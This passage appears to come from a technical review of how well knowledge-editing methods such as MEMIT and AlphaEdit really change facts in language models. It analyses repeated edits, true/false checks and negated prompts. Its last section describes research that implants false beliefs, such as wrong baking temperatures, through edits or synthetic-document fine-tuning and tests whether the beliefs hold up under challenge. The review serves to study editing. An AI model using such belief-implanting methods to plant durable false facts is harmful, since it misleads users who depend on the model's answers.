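Facts can change more than once, so an edited model may need further edits. Gu and colleagues first edited the 1,000 true answers into the model, then replaced them with false ones, and finally restored the true ones. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model chose the current target without any passage.

| Editor | Round 1: true answer | Round 2: false answer | Round 3: true answer again |
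|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

In many of the second-round choices, the model returned to the answer it had given before any editing. This is some of the best evidence in the experiment that the first edit had not removed the original answer. If it had, we would have no particular reason to expect the model to favour that answer after a second edit disturbed the first.

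The low scores in the second round are harder to interpret because the target is now false. An unedited model probably chooses a false answer less often than a true one, so its score on the false answers may have been no higher than 8.4%. Gu and colleagues don't report that score.

The first and third rounds have the same target and can be compared directly. AlphaEdit lost 22.6 points between them, and RLEdit ended below the unedited model's 33.7%. Gu and colleagues conclude that conflicting edits leave residues that permanently make the model's memory harder to change. However, by the third round the model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and long runs of edits damage models even when the facts are unrelated. A fair control would edit 1,000 unrelated facts in the second round and another 1,000 in the third, then test the facts from the first round.

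Between the first round and the third, AlphaEdit's score fell only without a passage and with irrelevant ones. It rose from 5.9% to 13.5% with passages for the original answer, from 93.5% to 96.0% with passages for the target, and from 53.6% to 60.8% with passages for a third answer. The repeated edits made the model less likely to choose the target without a relevant passage, but somewhat more likely to choose it when a passage supported a different answer.

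### Judging a statement true or false

Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods, with 2,000 edits per benchmark in batches of 100. They joined each edit prompt to its target to form a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." They then told the edited model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply with only "True" or "False".

The table gives the results for MEMIT. "Writes" is the percentage of edits for which the model's response to the edit prompt exactly matches the new answer, and "accepts" is the published percentage accuracy on the true-or-false test. Wiki-Counterfact is another set of false facts, such as that the BBC employs Carl Sagan.

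| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepts | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 93.4 | 37.3 | 98.2 | 64.6 |
| zsRE | 96.5 | 48.8 | 95.4 | 64.4 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 13.6 | 77.5 | 60.9 |
| MQuAKE | 69.9 | 14.9 | 96.7 | 32.8 |

On CounterFact, the edited Qwen model wrote the new answer 93.4% of the time but accepted the matching statement in only 37.3% of the cases counted. Liu and colleagues argue that the two tasks are about equally hard, so a gap this large suggests a shortcut.

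#### Is 37.3% below chance?

With two possible replies, 37.3% looks worse than guessing, as if the model were actively defending its original answer. The way Liu and colleagues compute accuracy rules out this reading. They drop every statement that the model called true both before and after the edit, because the edit had nothing to change there. They also drop statements on which the unedited model gave neither verdict. Accuracy is then

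accepts = FT / (FT + FF + TF)

where FT is the number of statements that went from "false" to "true", FF the number that stayed "false", and TF the number that went from "true" to "false". An unedited model has no changes at all, so it scores 0%, not 50%.

A model that answered by coin-flipping after the edit wouldn't score 50% either. Let p be the share of statements that the unedited model called true. Half of the others would change to "true", and half of the share p would change to "false", so

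accepts = ((1 − p)/2) / ((1 − p) + p/2) = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

Coin-flipping would score 50% if the unedited model had called none of the statements true, 44% if it had called 20% of them true and 33% if it had called half of them true. A score of 37.3% matches coin-flipping if that share was about 40%. Liu and colleagues don't report the share, so the score doesn't show whether the edited model did better or worse than chance.

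#### A retained fact or a habit of answering "false"

A model that rejects "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" may still have French stored as the answer, or it may reject almost any statement when told it is a strict fact-checker. Testing two more statements per fact, one with the original answer and one with a third answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

| Verdict on English (new) | Verdict on French (original) | Verdict on Finnish (third) | Most likely explanation |
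|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | False | The new answer has replaced the original |
| True | True | False | The model accepts both answers |
| False | True | False | The original answer still stands |
| False | False | False | The model tends to say "false", or has lost the fact |
| True | True | True | The model tends to say "true" |

Liu and colleagues tested only the statement with the new answer, so their scores can't distinguish between the rows that begin with the same verdict. The results do show signs of a habit, at least in the Qwen model. On Wiki-Counterfact, the share of new answers it wrote ranged from 6.4% to 61.6% across the nine methods, but acceptance stayed between 12.9% and 18.8%. MEMIT-LTI, the method with the fewest written answers, had the highest acceptance. If the verdicts depended on whether the edit had worked, acceptance should have risen with the share of written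 answers.

EMMET's results on MQuAKE suggest the opposite bias, toward answering "true". Its Qwen model wrote the new answer for 38.2% of the edits but accepted 74.1% of the statements, while the other eight methods were all below 17%. It is hard to see how an edit could make a model accept nearly twice as many new facts as it can state without also creating that bias.

The Llama results are stronger evidence that some edits change more than the answer word. Llama edited with AlphaEdit accepted 76.5% of the CounterFact statements and 70.9% of those from zsRE. On Wiki-Counterfact, it accepted 65.8% of the statements and wrote the new answer for 65.4%, so the two rates were nearly equal. Many verdicts changed from "false" to "true", and merely repeating "English" can't produce the word "true". Testing statements with a third answer would still be useful, because a model that had become more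 likely to accept any statement would show the same change.

### Completing a negated sentence

Liu and colleagues also inserted "not" into the prompts. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model should complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with anything except "English". They also made negated edits, in which the edit prompt ended in "is not" and the target was again "English". The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the target after MEMIT edits.

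| Benchmark | Edited with "is", tested with "is" | Edited with "is", tested with "is not" | Edited with "is not", tested with "is not" | Edited with "is not", tested with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On CounterFact, the model gave the new answer 98.2% of the time after "is" and 69.4% after "is not". Liu and colleagues conclude that the edit linked the subject to the new answer and that the words between them had little effect. They subtract the "is not" rate from the "is" rate to get a "rectified efficacy" of 28.8%.

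#### What unedited models do with "not"

The subtraction assumes that a model with a properly stored fact would never give the answer after "is not". But models often do, even for facts they learned in ordinary training. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that unedited models had answered correctly and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". The models repeated their original answer (here, "Madrid") in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5, a current commercial model, did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

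The highest rate, 71.1%, is for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model that Liu and colleagues edited. In their CounterFact test, the new answer appeared 98.2% of the time after "is" and 69.4% of the time after "is not", a ratio of 71%. The two figures agree partly by luck, because the studies used different prompts and graded the answers differently, and Llama 3.1's rate ranged from 57% on one set of factual questions to 87% on another. But the agreement suggests that a model still gives an edited answer to a negated prompt about as often as an answer it learned in training. If so, the 69.4% reflects the model's weakness with negation and provides almost no information about the edit.

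Language models have long handled negation poorly. In *What BERT is not* (2019), the early language model BERT always gave the false completion of sentences like "A robin is not a" a higher probability than the true one. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models of that period were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones.

Yoon and colleagues also traced how negation works inside four models. Certain attention heads retrieve less of the original answer, and certain feed-forward neurons promote another candidate of the same kind, such as "Paris" for "Madrid". If the suppression is too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer, the model repeats that answer, which happened more often when the model had been confident. An edit pushes the probability of the new answer towards 1 on the edit prompt, so the answer should be hard to suppress even if the edit stored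 it correctly.

Liu and colleagues report no results for unedited models on their negated prompts, so two controls are missing. The first is how often the unedited Llama completes "is not" with its own answer, "French". That rate would show how much of the 69.4% to expect from any well-known fact. The second is how often it completes "is not" with "English". That completion is correct before the edit, and Yoon and colleagues found that models have favourite answers under negation, so the rate may be well above zero.

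#### Where the new answer did disappear

On Wiki-Counterfact, MEMIT's score falls from 77.5% after "is" to 6.2% after "is not", and all nine methods score between 4.2% and 8.2% on the negated prompts with Llama and 14.8% or less with Qwen. Liu and colleagues write that every method collapses entirely on all four benchmarks, but the edited models nearly always avoided the wrong answer on these negated prompts.

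They don't explain the difference. The new answers may have been weaker on this benchmark, as the lower score after "is" suggests, and so easier to suppress. Exact matching could also have contributed if the model put other words before the answer. The drop is much smaller under the outranking criterion, where MEMIT's score on Wiki-Counterfact falls from 94.6% to 80.3% when "not" is added. In most cases the model no longer wrote the new answer but still gave it a higher probability than the original.

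#### Editing in a negated fact

The last column of the table is better evidence that the edit merely links the subject to a word. The edits taught the model to continue negated prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", with a word such as "English". The model then gave that word in response to the ordinary prompt in 81.5% of cases. Poor handling of negation can't explain this, because the test prompt contains none, and an unedited model would not often give the false answer to such a prompt.

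The result is less surprising because words after the subject don't change its key, so the two edits use the same key and "not" can affect only the search for the value vector. If the easiest way to make "English" likely after "is not" is to make it likely after any prompt about her language, the search will probably find that solution.

The 81.5% shows that MEMIT can't store what a negated sentence means. For an ordinary edit, it shows only that the wording between subject and answer has little influence on what the method writes into the weights. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) also edited negated facts into models, using AlphaEdit, to help them detect errors in negated text more reliably. The gain was slight, and on one benchmark the models got worse at judging the text without negation.

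### Could damage from editing explain the failures?

A model may fail a multiple-choice or true-or-false test because editing damaged its ability to follow instructions. A low score would then be evidence that the edit was harmful, but not that it was superficial.

For the choice test, the results with passages count against this explanation. Given a passage for the new answer, the models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose that answer 89% of the time, the same as the unedited model, so they could evidently still read a question, compare two options and reply with the right letter. The differences between methods also count against it, because AlphaEdit was the method that passed, even though Gu and colleagues found that it caused a steady decline on general benchmarks as the number of edits grew.

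The objection applies more strongly to the true-or-false results. Liu and colleagues made twice as many edits and deliberately did not test whether the models kept their other knowledge, so their study doesn't show how well the edited models still functioned. EMMET is a particular worry because it badly damaged Llama's general abilities in the CHED experiments. If the edits here did similar damage, the 74.1% acceptance on MQuAKE may come from a model that could no longer follow the task.

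Editing doesn't always cause such damage. Park and Jo tested their diffusion models on six general tasks, using the same examples before and after editing. Average scores stayed within 0.5 percentage points of the unedited model for LLaDA and within 1.8 points for Dream. These models generate text differently from Llama and Qwen, so the result doesn't show that the edits in the other studies were harmless, but the check is easy to run. An even simpler check is to ask the edited model true-or-false questions about facts that nobody edited.

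### How deep an edit goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured belief depth: whether a model uses an implanted fact in tasks only indirectly related to it, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal states for the implanted statement resemble those for true ones. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had the model program a smart oven, told it to distrust its recent training, and set a second model to argue with it over four turns. In the tests of behaviour, a judge decided whether each reply fitted the implanted fact or the true one, so a low score means that most of the clear replies fitted the true fact. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that assumed the fact was true, mixed with as many ordinary web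 pages, mostly succeeded, except with facts that contradict basic knowledge. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because each fact was a narrative of several paragraphs that had to be split into single-sentence edits, although making more edits per claim brought no consistent improvement. The depth also seems to have to come from the weights, since *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models gave up facts supplied in the prompt more easily when challenged, even if they had been trained to accept them. The form of the question mattered even after fine-tuning on documents. A model trained to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.
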